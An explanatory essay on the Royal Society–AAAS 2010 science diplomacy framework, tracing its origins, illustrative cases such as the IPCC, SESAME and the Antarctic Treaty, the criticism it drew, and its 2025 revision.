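# The Royal Society–AAAS 2010 Science Diplomacy Framework and Its Three Dimensions

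## How the 2010 report came about

Science diplomacy refers loosely to work that involves both science and relations between countries, such as when a climatologist briefs treaty negotiators or physicists from two hostile countries keep talking to each other. In January 2010 the Royal Society, Britain's national academy of science, published a short policy document, *New frontiers in science diplomacy*, based on a two-day meeting it had held with the American Association for the Advancement of Science (AAAS) in June 2009. *New frontiers in science diplomacy* divided the field into three dimensions. Science in diplomacy means informing foreign policy with scientific advice. Diplomacy for science means using diplomacy to make international scientific cooperation possible. Science for diplomacy means using scientific cooperation to improve relations between countries. Officials, academies and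 teachers of science diplomacy adopted the three labels within a few years.

### Some terms

Foreign policy is what a government wants from the rest of the world and how it plans to get it. Diplomacy, the negotiation and steady contact between governments, is one of the means, alongside trade measures, aid and force. At a workshop of the US National Academies, written up in *Science for Diplomacy—Diplomacy for Science*, Lama Youssef of Syria pointed out that Webster's Dictionary defines diplomacy both as "the art and practice of conducting negotiations between nations" and, more loosely, as "a skill in handling affairs without arousing hostility". Only governments, or people acting for them, can practise diplomacy in the first sense, but anyone can in the second, including a chemist at a conference. Some of the argument about science diplomacy probably arises because speakers and listeners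 have different senses in mind.

A national academy is a self-governing body that elects eminent scientists as members and independently advises government and the public. The Royal Society, the UK's national academy of sciences, was founded in 1660. It has had a Foreign Secretary to correspond with scientists abroad since 1723, nearly sixty years before the British government appointed one of its own. AAAS, by contrast, is a membership association that anyone can join. It publishes the journal *Science*.

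Joseph Nye, a political scientist at Harvard, coined "soft power" for influence through attraction and persuasion. Its opposite, hard power, coerces by military or economic means. Diplomats also distinguish track one, official talks between governments, from track two, informal talks among people outside government that are meant to influence those inside it. Track two differs from private conversation because it has this link to political leaders. Through the 1980s, for instance, the American and Soviet academies of science ran parallel committees on arms control, and in Cold War meetings between academies both sides openly accepted that the other would report back to its political leaders.

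### Why interest revived after 2000

Scientists had been active between the blocs during the Cold War, and interest fell away when it ended. The first sign of a revival came from inside the US State Department. In 1998 Secretary of State Madeleine Albright asked the National Academy of Sciences to study how science bore on foreign policy. As Neureiter, in *Science and Technology and US Foreign Policy*, recalled, the study took 18 months and found that sixteen of the stated goals of American foreign policy involved serious questions of science, technology or health, which the department was not equipped to handle. Congress directed the department to create a post of science adviser, according to the State Department Office of Inspector General, and Norman Neureiter, an organic chemist who had come from Texas Instruments, became its first holder in September 2000. He had a staff of three in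 a department that a former White House science adviser had called the most technophobic culture he had ever met. Neureiter's remedy was to bring in scientists on fellowships. There were five when he arrived, and by the time of his talk, some years after he had left the post, there were between 40 and 45. (The office did not become permanent: under a reorganisation that the department announced in April 2025, FedScoop reported, it would cease to exist as a standalone unit.)

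Britain set up its Science and Innovation Network in 2001. By 2009 the network had about ninety staff in forty cities, mostly working from embassies and consulates. They had no research money of their own, so they looked for partners for British scientists and followed science policy in their host countries.

Japan adopted a formal science diplomacy policy in 2007 with four objectives: to negotiate places for Japanese scientists in international programmes, to supply scientific advice to international policymaking, to help developing countries build scientific capacity, and to use science to project power in ways that would raise Japan's prestige and attract investment. The first two are close to what the Royal Society would soon call diplomacy for science and science in diplomacy. The fourth refers to national advantage more directly than any of the Society's three definitions.

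In the United States the motive had more to do with reputation. Lord and Turekian (2007), in *Time for a new era of science diplomacy*, argued that science diplomacy was critical to building good relations with foreign societies, and that non-governmental scientific organisations were good conduits for it. AAAS opened a Center for Science Diplomacy the following year, with Vaughan Turekian as director and Neureiter as senior adviser. The reasoning, according to an AAAS news item in *Science* (2008), was that surveys in many countries showed strong disapproval of American government policy but very positive views of American science, so science still looked like a workable channel for diplomacy.

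Neureiter acknowledged that a programme of this kind supports research partly as an instrument of foreign policy, and that American science agencies, which award grants on merit alone, could not easily fund it. When Neureiter ran a programme of cooperation with Japan in the 1960s, President Kennedy's science adviser objected that science done for political reasons might be bad science. Neureiter answered that the managers had to make sure it was good. The worry came up again in London.

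Two speeches in 2009 gave science diplomacy political weight. Gordon Brown, the British prime minister, used his Romanes Lecture at Oxford on 27 February to call for a new role for science in international policymaking and diplomacy. Barack Obama, speaking in Cairo on 4 June, promised Muslim-majority countries a technology fund, centres of scientific excellence and American science envoys. The report emphasises the Cairo speech, but Obama gave it two days after the London meeting ended, so the delegates could not have been responding to it.

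### The meeting of 1–2 June 2009

Almost 200 ministers, diplomats, scientists, officials, business leaders, journalists and others from twenty countries attended the meeting at the Royal Society's building in London. The British government's chief scientific adviser and Nina Fedoroff, Neureiter's second successor at the State Department, opened the first day. Speakers from the Chinese embassy, the Japanese foreign ministry, the European Commission, India and Brazil followed, as did the chairman of Shell UK. The second day covered development, the Arctic and nuclear arms control, and Rwanda's science minister spoke in the closing session. The organisers had left the meaning of "science diplomacy" open for discussion, but their synopsis on the event page, *New frontiers in science diplomacy* (2009), already described science as a source of soft power in foreign policy.

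Not everyone agreed that this was a good use of science. John Beddington, the government's chief scientific adviser, agreed that scientific collaboration could be a "blueprint for international diplomacy", but warned of dangers for scientists who joined "the diplomatic game" if science ended up serving political ends. Chris Whitty, chief scientific adviser at the Department for International Development, supported collaboration with poor countries when it aimed to improve the lives of the poor, but questioned whether using science to support social stability or wider political goals would be effective.

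The sharpest account of the meeting came from SciDev.Net, a news site on science and development. Its blog post from the second day, *Science diplomacy: the case for caution* (2009), opened by complaining that scientists who meet to discuss policy soon drop the standards of evidence they would expect in their own work. Two days later, in *The limits of science diplomacy*, the site's director, Dickson (2009), discussed the SESAME synchrotron, an example popular with the meeting's enthusiasts. SESAME, then under construction in Jordan, is a shared research facility whose members include Israel, Iran and the Palestinian Authority. Its backers hoped it would help bring peace to the region, but several countries were reluctant to support it until the Palestinian question was settled, which suggests that political agreement may have to come first. Dickson thought the most contentious subject at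 the meeting was help for science in developing countries. Real partnership requires people to meet as equals and be open with each other, whereas diplomats' job is to defend their own country's interests. He supported a version of science diplomacy that respected the difference between science and politics, and thought it dangerous to act as if one could replace the other.

In *Science Diplomacy*, Dabelko (2009) of the Wilson Center, a Washington research institute, replied that this standard was too high. Dabelko wrote that nobody expects scientific contacts to settle a whole conflict, and that it was premature to declare failure when so few people had studied the matter. The first point is fair, but Dickson had not declared failure, and the shortage of studies weakens claims of success as much as claims of failure. Dabelko partly conceded this, noting that success often means that a conflict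 did not happen, which is hard to measure.

*science diplomacy case for caution*, a consultant's blog post from June 2009, objected that the meeting had produced little evidence that it was useful to group all these activities under a single term. The blogger then distinguished two senses of the term, diplomacy for science and science for diplomacy, and placed expert advice to negotiators, on river water for example, under the second. Two of the three labels were therefore already in use seven months before the report came out, and the Royal Society's version gave advice a separate heading.

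### What kind of document it is

The Royal Society published the report on 12 January 2010 as policy document 01/10. The Society's *Miliband urges greater role for science in diplomacy* (2010) records that the British foreign secretary, David Miliband, called for closer links between science and politics that same day. He was addressing the InterAcademy Panel, a network of 103 science academies that the Society was hosting for its 350th anniversary. Ben Koppelman, Natalie Day, Neil Davison, Tracey Elliott and James Wilsdon of the Society's Science Policy Centre wrote the report. An advisory group of six, including Turekian, designed the meeting's agenda and reviewed the draft.

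AAAS was the Royal Society's partner in the meeting, but the report carries only the Royal Society's name and copyright. The National Academies' write-up of their workshop credited the report to both organisations, which now also describe it as a joint publication. That description is nearly right given Turekian's part in the report, but Royal Society staff drafted it in London.

The report summarises a discussion and recommends policy. It does not sample cases or test whether cooperation improved relations in any of them. It cites an unpublished transcript for what people said at the meeting, so readers cannot tell how widely the delegates shared a given conclusion. It calls the concept "fluid" and says only that it could "usefully be applied" to three areas of policy, which leaves open whether those areas are exhaustive or can overlap. The Society's press release, *Science as a diplomatic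 tool* (2010), was less careful. It presented the Large Hadron Collider and the ITER fusion reactor as cases where scientific collaboration "has led the way" for diplomacy. The closest statement in the report is Beddington's remark that such collaboration can lead the way.

The drafters also had a stake in the subject. The report describes their own Science Policy Centre, then new, as helping scientists engage policymakers in each of the three dimensions, so the framework also outlined the centre's work.

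The main recommendation to foreign ministries was to give science a larger place in their strategies and to draw more on scientific advice. The practical suggestions under it mostly concern staff:

- tell embassies, including every head of mission, why science matters
- put science policy into the training of new diplomats, and give science officers diplomatic training
- bring more scientists in as senior advisers
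- recruit more science graduates into the general intake
- second diplomats and scientists to each other's institutions
- have independent scientific bodies brief ministry and embassy staff

Britain's Foreign Office had already appointed its first chief scientific adviser, David Clary, in the summer of 2009. *New Frontiers in Science Diplomacy*, published in 2010, asked governments to review visa rules and security controls, which had kept many scientists from Islamic countries out of Britain and the United States after September 2001. It accepted that some research is dual use, with both civilian and military applications, but recommended that officials also weigh the diplomatic value of working together in sensitive fields.

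The report then sets out three priorities. The first was scientific partnership with the Middle East and the wider Islamic world, including an *Atlas of Islamic-World Science and Innovation* in which the Society was a partner. The second was nuclear disarmament, with a conference to review the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty due in May 2010. The third was the governance of spaces beyond any country's jurisdiction, such as Antarctica, the high seas and outer space. Each had a session at the London meeting, so the choice partly reflects the agenda the organisers had set beforehand.

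### How the vocabulary spread

Participants referred to the report several times at the US workshop where Youssef quoted the dictionary, held soon after the report came out, and the National Academies printed the three dimensions with short explanations. The meaning of science for diplomacy had already shifted slightly, from improving relations between countries, as the Royal Society had defined it, to improving *strained* relations. Hernan Chaimovich of Brazil objected to this implication in American usage because it could draw attention away from regions such as Latin America where there was no conflict to repair. Others disliked the word "diplomacy" itself. The US National Science Foundation has a mandate to advance science but not to conduct foreign policy, so "international cooperation" was a safer label for an agency like that.

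The European Commission first used the term "science diplomacy" officially in 2012. By 2015, the British Foreign Office's chief scientific adviser and a colleague were using the three labels as ordinary working terms for parliamentary readers. *Why Science Is in the Diplomatic Tool Kit* (Grimes and Hennessey, 2015) related science in diplomacy to evidence-based policy and gave the example of the Fukushima nuclear accident, when the British embassy decided on scientific advice not to evacuate its staff from Tokyo.

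Training courses followed. One European online course, 

 from the project behind S4D4C's *The Royal Society and AAAS's Conceptual Framework*, teaches the three dimensions as the first taxonomy of the field and a contribution that every science diplomat should know. "First" is generous, given Japan's four objectives of 2007, but no earlier scheme caught on in the same way. The two bodies themselves, in the Royal Society's *New frontiers in science diplomacy: Updating the concept for the next 15 years*, point to high-profile conferences, training programmes and national strategies as signs of how far the concept had travelled. They also tie the framework to its moment, the start of the Obama administration and the last months of a Labour government in Britain.

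Academic writing grew as well. According to Malay Mail (2026), a study in *Scientometrics* by Anna-Lena Rüland and colleagues mapped two decades of scholarship and found that a few publications in the early 2000s had grown into a large but fragmented field. The 2010 report can't account for all of that growth, since interest was already rising before it. *Science diplomacy – 15 years on*, the summary of a roundtable on the framework that the Royal Society and AAAS held in November 2023, still called the three labels a useful structure, though one in need of some clarification. In February 2025 the two bodies replaced the three labels with two.

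## The three dimensions and the cases used to explain them

Each dimension of the 2010 framework combines a means with an end, and different people do the work.

| Dimension | Means | End | Who acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science in diplomacy | Scientific advice | Foreign policy that takes account of the evidence | Scientists, academies and expert panels advise; ministers and diplomats use the advice |
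| Diplomacy for science | Negotiation, joint funding, help with visas and contracts | Research that scientists or countries could not manage alone | Governments, embassies and funding agencies |
| Science for diplomacy | Scientific cooperation and the appeal of science | Better relations between countries | Scientists and academies, often with a government behind them |

The S4D4C training text adds that countries negotiate access to foreign research to strengthen their own research, a motive the Royal Society's definition of diplomacy for science leaves out.

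### Science in diplomacy

The Royal Society's main example of scientific advice to diplomats was the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which the World Meteorological Organization and the UN Environment Programme set up in 1988. The IPCC does no research of its own. Thousands of volunteer scientists review the published research and write periodic assessments of it. The assessments recommend no policies, but they give governments a shared set of facts to negotiate from, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reflections from the IPCC Plenary in Lima on the Road to COP30*.

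The IPCC's reports reach negotiators through governments, which are its members. The governments meet in plenary sessions and decide by consensus. They agree on an outline, scientists write the report, reviewers comment, and the governments then go through the content and wording before approving it. A government that has approved a finding will probably find it awkward to dispute it at the next climate conference. The Paris Agreement of 2015 added a fixed occasion for using the reports, the global stocktake. Climate Analytics' *IPCC input into the second Global Stocktake still on the table* (2025) describes the stocktake as a formal assessment every five years, informed by the IPCC's work.

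It is uncertain whether the next IPCC reports will be ready for the second stocktake. Governments failed to agree on delivery dates in Lima in October 2025, and again in March 2026. Carbon Brief's *IPCC frustrating and disappointing meeting leaves AR7 timeline in deadlock* recounts that small island developing states are among those that want the reports in time. Governments are now negotiating over the timing of the advice, a dispute that better science won't settle.

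The United States has meanwhile stopped taking part in the IPCC. On 7 January 2026 President Trump announced that it would leave 66 international bodies, including the panel. According to Carbon Brief's *What Trump’s US exit from UNFCCC and IPCC could mean* (2026), the IPCC has no formal withdrawal procedure, because any member of the UN or the World Meteorological Organization may participate. A government leaves by no longer participating, and the United States had already been absent for a year. In early 2025 it missed a plenary session for the first time since 1988. It also missed the next one, in Lima, nominated no authors for the current assessment and paid nothing in 2025. Historically it had provided about 30 per cent of all voluntary contributions, roughly $67 million.

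American scientists, however, are still taking part. Carbon Brief counted 55 authors with American affiliations across the three main reports of the current assessment. They joined through other channels, and universities and philanthropies are raising money for their travel. The American government no longer has a say over the wording, so it also lacks whatever commitment comes from having approved the text.

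The Royal Society also said that both scientists and diplomats need certain skills for advice to be useful. Scientists have to explain their work in terms that suit the policy question, including where the evidence is thin, and diplomats have to know enough science to use what they hear. The Royal Society was most concerned about delegations from developing countries, whose officials might lack the expertise to negotiate technical questions about patents or climate. Its examples of a remedy included workshops that the InterAcademy Panel and the European Climate Foundation ran in Africa, Asia and Latin America before the 2009 Copenhagen climate conference. Such training helps a government that wants advice but can't use it. Few governments have more scientific expertise to call on than the United States, where the obstacle was instead an unwillingness to use advice, a problem the 2010 report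 discusses very little.

### Diplomacy for science

The 2010 report describes a top-down form of diplomacy for science, in which governments set the priorities, and a bottom-up form, in which researchers find each other and need help overcoming obstacles.

The framework gives two examples of the top-down form. One is ITER, an experimental reactor meant to show that nuclear fusion, the process that powers the sun, can work as a source of energy. The other is the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator at CERN, the European physics laboratory near Geneva. The argument for diplomacy here is mostly financial, because such machines need large investments up front, carry large risks and exceed the budget of any one country. Fifteen years later, the Royal Society's *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption* (2025), the report that replaced the framework, still described ITER as aiming to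 demonstrate that fusion is viable. The governments behind such a project have to keep their commitments through many elections and policy changes before anyone knows whether the machine works.

The bottom-up form is far more common but gets less attention. Two laboratories that want to work together may need a contract, an agreement about who owns the results, visas and a funder in each country. Britain held regular high-level meetings on science with Brazil, China, India, Russia, South Africa and South Korea, and its research councils had opened offices in Beijing, Brussels, New Delhi and Washington. The Royal Society said such arrangements had led to several joint funding schemes, including the UK-India Education and Research Initiative.

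Some of these arrangements have since weakened. Western institutions halted their partnerships with Russia after the invasion of Ukraine in February 2022. The Royal Society noted in 2025 that the United States and China had recently renewed their science agreement but left out sensitive technologies such as artificial intelligence and semiconductors. Researchers may start a collaboration themselves, but it seems they can continue it only while their governments allow it.

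### Science for diplomacy

The Royal Society listed five types of science for diplomacy:

- **Science cooperation agreements.** The United States signed them with the Soviet Union and China in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2004 a science agreement was its first bilateral treaty with Libya, after Libya had given up its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes.
- **New institutions.** CERN is the report's best example.
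- **Educational scholarships.** The Newton International Fellowships, for instance, bring young researchers to Britain and then support their ties with British institutions.
- **Track two diplomacy.** The Cold War meetings between the American and Soviet academies were of this kind.
- **Science festivals and exhibitions.** These work best, the report suggests, when they draw on the history of science, in which China, India, Iran and other Islamic countries take particular pride.

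The report's examples don't show that science cooperation agreements can start an improvement in political relations, though they may help to consolidate one. According to the report, countries have used the agreements to "symbolise improving political relations", which suggests that the improvement was already under way. Libya, for example, gave up its weapons before signing its agreement.

### SESAME

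SESAME is a harder test because its members include countries that were hostile to each other when it began and still are. It is a synchrotron, a machine that sends electrons around a ring so that they give off intense light, mainly X-rays. Researchers use the light to study materials such as battery components and ancient human teeth.

*From dreams to beams* (Rabinovici, 2023) dates the idea for SESAME to a conversation in a corridor at CERN in 1993, shortly after the Oslo Accords between Israel and the Palestine Liberation Organization. Rabinovici, an Israeli physicist, is one of SESAME's founders. Germany offered parts of a synchrotron that it was about to dismantle in Berlin. Several of the prospective members had no relations with each other, so the founders followed an early CERN practice and had each government send its membership document to UNESCO. They also copied most of CERN's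 statutes. Jordan became the host because it had diplomatic relations with everyone involved.

The 2010 report expected SESAME to be fully operational in 2012. It opened on 16 May 2017, and the first users arrived in July 2018. The main problem was money. By 2008 Jordan had put up the building, but it was almost empty, and early in 2011 the project was still $35 million short, according to Brumfiel, in *Synchrotron project weathers Middle-East storm*. In 2012 Iran, Israel, Jordan and Turkey promised $5 million each, which persuaded the European Union and Italy to contribute. Iran has not paid, and blames sanctions. The project also lost two Iranian participants to assassination in 2010, and the building's roof collapsed under snow in December 2013.

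SESAME now works as a laboratory. Lausi, Gillies and Heuer (2025) report in *SESAME* that it has five beamlines (workstations that draw light from the ring) in operation and room for more than twenty. Scientists from 45 countries had submitted 1,038 proposals, and its work had led to 133 publications by March 2025. Its budget was about $5.3 million in 2022, which is very small for a machine of this kind.

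SESAME's members are Cyprus, Egypt, Iran, Israel, Jordan, Pakistan, Palestine and Turkey. Bahrain, which the 2010 report also listed, is no longer a member. Pakistan had indicated by 2025 that it was inclined to leave, but the European synchrotron ESRF (2026), which hosted the SESAME Council's meeting in Grenoble in May 2026, still listed it as a member. In September 2026, Germany signed an agreement to become an associate member, according to *ألمانيا عضو منتسب في المركز الدولي لضوء السنكروترون (سيسامي)* (2026), an article on the Jordanian news site Khaberni.

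Two of the members, Iran and Israel, have been at war in the meantime. Iranian missiles struck Israel's Weizmann Institute of Science in June 2025, according to the New York Daily News' *Missiles target science and the world pays the price* (2026). Iranian authorities say the American and Israeli offensive that began in February 2026 has hit more than thirty universities, according to SciDev.Net's *Iran war hits ‘centres of hope’, halts science research* (2026). Neither country has left SESAME. That is some evidence of resilience, though staying on the membership list takes little effort, and ESRF did not mention which delegations came to Grenoble.

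Rabinovici has seen SESAME improve relations among individuals. He describes council meetings as a parallel universe in which officials and scientists from the region worked on a common project, and notes that Israelis had never before done research at a facility in an Arab country. There is much less evidence of improvement between governments. Lausi and colleagues, who include the president of the SESAME Council, write that the laboratory has brought excellent science to the region but that its second objective, getting hostile countries to work together for peaceful ends, "remains elusive". This admission carries weight because people in their position have good reason to present the results more favourably. It also fits the 2010 report's concession that science alone could do little for peace in the Middle East.

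CERN supports the idea less strongly than SESAME's founders hoped because, as Rabinovici himself observes, Europeans built it after their war had ended with a clear winner. It may have helped former enemies get used to peace, but it didn't have to bring peace about.

### Antarctica and the Arctic

The Antarctic Treaty is the report's most ambitious case, because the Royal Society credits scientific cooperation with helping two nuclear powers talk about weapons.

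1. After the Second World War the great military fear was that rockets would carry nuclear weapons. In 1955 President Eisenhower proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union fly surveillance missions over each other's territory, so that each could see that the other was not preparing to attack. The Soviet Union refused.
2. Both countries did agree to join the International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated research that ran from July 1957 to December 1958. It included study of the upper atmosphere with rockets and satellites, so each side could show what its rockets could do, in public and without threatening anyone.
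3. Once both had launched satellites, pressure grew for controls on ballistic missiles and on nuclear tests in space. Neither government was ready to negotiate about these directly.
4. They could negotiate about Antarctica. Talks on keeping the continent free of weapons had to deal with military restrictions and with inspections to verify them, so they served as a surrogate for the arms-control talks that the two sides could not yet hold.
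5. Governments signed the treaty in December 1959, and it came into force in 1961. It sets aside claims to territory without accepting or rejecting them, guarantees freedom of research, and bans military activity, nuclear tests and the dumping of radioactive waste. The report calls it the first nuclear arms control agreement.

The sequence is plausible, and the treaty is still in force, but it is less clear how much credit science deserves. Both governments wanted a way to discuss inspection, and neither had much to lose in Antarctica. Scientific cooperation gave them a respectable subject and a habit of working together there. The report does not address whether they would have found another route without it.

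*New Frontiers in Science Diplomacy* expressed hope that something similar could happen in the Arctic. Another coordinated programme, the International Polar Year, had just ended, and melting ice was opening the Arctic Ocean to shipping, fishing and drilling. The report suggested starting with the centre of the ocean, which lies outside any country's jurisdiction. Countries would study it together. Their armed forces would then help with search and rescue and with environmental disasters, and this contact might eventually allow the countries to discuss more sensitive military questions.

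The natural forum was the Arctic Council, which the Arctic states founded in 1996. The report wrongly limits its membership to the five coastal states; it has eight members. A few weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, the other seven members agreed to boycott future meetings and halted the Council's work, as the Royal Society recorded in 2025. Some project-level work has since resumed.

The 2010 report contains a better explanation for the difference than hostility alone, since Washington and Moscow were also hostile to each other in 1958. Antarctica is a remote continent surrounded by ocean, while the Arctic is an ocean surrounded by the territory of states that have energy, fisheries and shipping to protect. The Council had no mandate to discuss military security, and its members saw no need for a new legal regime. Nor was there a potential arms agreement that needed a neutral place.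 If countries can use cooperation to signal that relations are improving, they can signal the opposite by stopping it, as the seven did.

### Sorting the cases by activity and by purpose

If the three dimensions were separate categories, each case would fall into the same one whether it was sorted by activity or by purpose. The activities are advising a government, negotiating and paying for research, and doing scientific work together across a border. The purposes are better policy, better science and better relations.

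| Case | Where the 2010 report puts it | By activity | By purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC | Science in diplomacy | Science in diplomacy | Science in diplomacy |
| US–Chinese nuclear glossary | Science in diplomacy | Science for diplomacy | Science in diplomacy and science for diplomacy |
| CERN | Science for diplomacy, but its collider under diplomacy for science | Diplomacy for science | Diplomacy for science and science for diplomacy |
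| Antarctic Treaty | A separate case study on the soft power of science | Diplomacy for science | Science for diplomacy |

The IPCC is consistently classed as science in diplomacy, but CERN fits two dimensions. Governments had to negotiate a treaty, pay for the laboratory and agree on how to run it, which is diplomacy for science. They also founded it to rebuild relations after the war, which is science for diplomacy. The Royal Society credits CERN with some of the first post-war contacts between German and Israeli scientists and with keeping links to the Eastern bloc open during the Cold War. The 2010 report discusses CERN under science for diplomacy and its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, under diplomacy for science. S4D4C's course repeats this split without comment.

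The nuclear glossary is a smaller case but just as awkward to classify. A group of Chinese arms-control scientists and a committee of the US National Academy of Sciences compiled the first Chinese-English list of nuclear security terms. The report counts it as scientific advice, presumably because negotiators need to know what the other side's words mean. But the compilers wanted to remove barriers to "exchanges" and cooperation as well as to diplomacy, and they worked across a political divide on a subject where trust is scarce. The report's chapter on science for diplomacy praises this kind of work, such as American and Soviet research on how to verify arms control agreements.

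The report puts some similar activities under different dimensions. It counts Newton fellowships, which use British money to bring foreign researchers to Britain, as science for diplomacy, but joint funding with India as diplomacy for science. In 2008 Norway's foreign minister suggested a panel on nuclear disarmament modelled on the IPCC. The report discusses this suggestion under science for diplomacy, although the IPCC itself is its leading example of science in diplomacy. By 2025 the Royal Society and AAAS had accepted that some activities belong in more than one category.

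Purpose looks like the better criterion, since the definition of science for diplomacy depends on the aim of improving relations. Without that aim, a project is only scientific cooperation. But a project with many participants rarely has only one purpose. The Royal Society acknowledged that scientists usually want good colleagues, facilities and funding, while foreign ministries want contacts they can use. A physicist who applies for time at SESAME may have quite different aims from the official who approved the country's contribution, and the project may satisfy both of them or only one.

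The choice of label affects what counts as success. According to the Royal Society's 2025 report, CERN has ended its cooperation agreement with Russia and the participation of Russian scientists in its programmes. This is a loss of collaborators and expertise if CERN's purpose is physics, but a much more serious reversal if its purpose in keeping eastern links open throughout the Cold War was to maintain relations. A government that wanted to isolate Russia could regard the same decision as successful diplomacy, and none of the three definitions covers cooperation that ends for that reason.

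## What critics said and how the framework was revised

### Overlap and motive

Cases that fit two dimensions, or none, troubled even supporters of the 2010 framework. In 2017 Peter Gluckman, Vaughan Turekian, Robin Grimes and Teruo Kishi proposed an alternative in *Science Diplomacy: A Pragmatic Perspective from the Inside*. All four had advised governments on science, and Turekian had helped to prepare the 2010 report. They sorted actions by whose needs they serve:

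- actions that directly advance a country's national needs, for instance by exercising soft power, serving economic interests or promoting innovation
- actions that address cross-border interests, such as a resource that neighbouring countries share
- actions that mainly meet global needs, including the care of spaces outside any country's jurisdiction

"Science Diplomacy: A Pragmatic Perspective from the Inside" (2017) starts from a premise that the 2010 report mostly left unstated, that a government will invest in science diplomacy only if doing so directly or indirectly advances its national interest. The paper groups activities by whether they serve national needs, cross-border interests or global needs. A ministry that has to justify its spending probably finds these categories more useful than the 2010 report's three dimensions.

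The revised categories still overlap. An agreement on a shared river serves each country's own needs as well as a cross-border interest. The IPCC serves a global need, but a small island state may support it to help ensure its own survival. If all science diplomacy has to serve the national interest in some way, the three categories differ mainly in how directly it does so.

The best defence of the 2010 framework is that it was a checklist of areas the report itself called "related", so overlap between them does little harm. The roundtable of November 2023, whose participants included Chris Whitty, one of the doubters in 2009, still found the structure useful. The labels for the three areas may have done more damage than the overlap. According to the Royal Society's 2025 report, people kept mixing them up because they sound so alike.

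### Idealised science and missing competition

A more serious charge is that the framework describes science as its admirers would like it to be. In *Romancing science for global solutions*, Rungius and Flink (2020) analysed advocates' writing about science diplomacy, including the opening lines of the 2010 report, and reconstructed the story these texts share. In this story, the world faces threats that cross borders, but each government looks after its own interests and territory, and no world government can make them all cooperate. Diplomacy alone is therefore stuck, and science comes to its aid because it is supposedly cooperative and rational by nature.

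The last step is weak because agreement on the facts does not change what each country gains by leaving the costs to others. The Royal Society and AAAS came close to conceding this in their November 2023 discussion paper. They wrote that the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity had diagnosed their problems accurately, but that solutions at scale had not followed. They also gave a counterexample, the Montreal Protocol of 1987, in which governments acted on scientific advice and phased out chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer. The 2010 framework does not help predict when scientific advice will lead to action.

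Rungius and Flink expected the idealised picture to do harm by disappointing people and leading politicians to use science for their own purposes. Flink (2020) also wrote that such promises "overbook expectations" of both science and foreign policy. Leiden University's *Actions and lofty promises of science diplomacy* argues that governments exploit the common belief that science is apolitical when they use it to influence a rival's officials or public, and that the more openly they do this, the less reason people have to keep believing it.

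The framework's main omission is competition. Two of its three definitions mention cooperation and none mentions competition, yet embassies' science attachés also recruit foreign researchers and promote their own country's laboratories. Spain's 2016 science diplomacy strategy aimed to attract talent and foreign investment as well as strengthen cooperation. Examples of competition already existed when the 2010 report was written, including Japan's policy and the Russian expedition that planted a flag on the seabed at the North Pole in 2007.

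In its 2010 report, the Royal Society did warn that it would be "naive" to exaggerate what science could do, noted that "competition hasn't gone away", and acknowledged that science had always contributed to military power. But the first warning concerned only the Middle East and the wider Islamic world, and in the passage on competition, the Society also said it was short-sighted to see the growth of Chinese, Indian and Brazilian science mainly as a threat. Readers who learned only the three definitions would have seen none of these caveats, so the criticism applies more to the framework than to the whole report.

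After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Olšáková and Robinson (2022) argued in *Global conflict and the rise of 'post naïve' science diplomacy* that a new era was beginning. The invasion made the optimism of 2010 look dated, but it's less clear that the critics have shown science diplomacy to be ineffective. S4D4C's *A Critical Reflection on the Science Diplomacy Discourse* points out that the critics all target the concept and its use as a label, not the practices behind it. Rungius and Flink, for example, studied what advocates wrote and did not test whether any project had improved relations.

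### A view from the Global North

The 2010 report gives some support to the complaint that its concept reflects the priorities of rich Western countries. One of its two long case studies covers using science to improve relations with the Islamic world. It compares the 13,444 scientific publications that 17 Arab countries together produced in 2005 with Harvard's 15,455, and raises the question of whether partners there were qualified for joint research. Gluckman and his co-authors later wrote that the subtext of the 2009 meeting was using science to reduce tensions between Western and Muslim-majority countries. Science for diplomacy has less to offer a country without such tensions, as Chaimovich had objected on behalf of Latin America.

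Critics also raised concerns about power. *Science diplomacy in the Global South* (2023) notes that science and technology can sustain domination and inequality between countries as well as harmony. One familiar example is "helicopter" research, in which scientists from richer countries work in poorer ones with little or no local involvement. Helping such a team get visas and permits counts as diplomacy for science under the 2010 definition, which doesn't address who benefits. A larger example came during the pandemic, when some lower- and middle-income countries could not get key technologies and products, which damaged trust and led to calls to reform intellectual property rules.

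However, *Science diplomacy from a nation states perspective* (2025) finds that a growing number of countries in the Global South practise science diplomacy, both to advance their national interests and to address global challenges. *Science diplomacy in the Global South* itself says that the name is flexible enough for everyone to make it their own. The claim that the North imposed the concept therefore seems too strong. The complaint about unequal partnerships remains valid, since a government can adopt the vocabulary of science diplomacy and still be treated unequally by its partners.

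### A label for almost anything

That flexibility has a drawback. Rungius and Flink searched publication databases and the archives of *Nature* and *Science* and found only two uses of the term "science diplomacy" between 1945 and 2000. By 2020, when Turchetti, Adamson and colleagues (2020) described its spread through government offices after Barack Obama took office, historians were calling it a "buzzword". Universities and individual academics now say they practise science diplomacy, and some universities offer degrees in it.

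In a 2023 discussion paper, the Royal Society and AAAS suggested keeping the three dimensions but counting international research as science diplomacy only if someone means it to affect relations between countries. Without that motive, a joint project between a researcher in Malaysia and another in Germany is international science. The test is hard to apply when a funder and a scientist want different things, but it would at least exclude most ordinary collaboration.

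Other critics, writing in a 2024 special issue of the AAAS journal *Science & Diplomacy* published as part of the review, proposed a fourth dimension for conflict and security. The Royal Society credits the idea to articles by Pitteloud and Müller. The new dimension would have covered cases where science causes rivalry, such as American and Chinese competition over semiconductors. But activities in all three original dimensions also take place during conflict, so adding a fourth would have created new overlaps. Advice on verifying an arms treaty, for instance, would belong under both the new dimension and science in diplomacy.

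### The revision of February 2025

The review began with the London roundtable in November 2023 and continued with meetings in Denver, Kigali, Kyoto and Budapest. The special issue added authors from Cuba, China, Ukraine, South Africa and elsewhere. The Royal Society and AAAS published the result, *Science diplomacy in an era of disruption*, on 14 February 2025, after consulting leaders from 16 countries.

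The 2025 report accepts much of the criticism. It describes the 2010 report as tied to a more optimistic age and says a central critique is that the earlier report assumed a commitment to multilateralism that now seems unrealistic. It adds that the Cold War examples are less relevant to the wars in Ukraine, the Middle East and Sudan, and that the 2010 report had not considered large companies as diplomatic actors. Science diplomacy is now a tool that governments and others use for objectives the rest of the world may see as good or bad.

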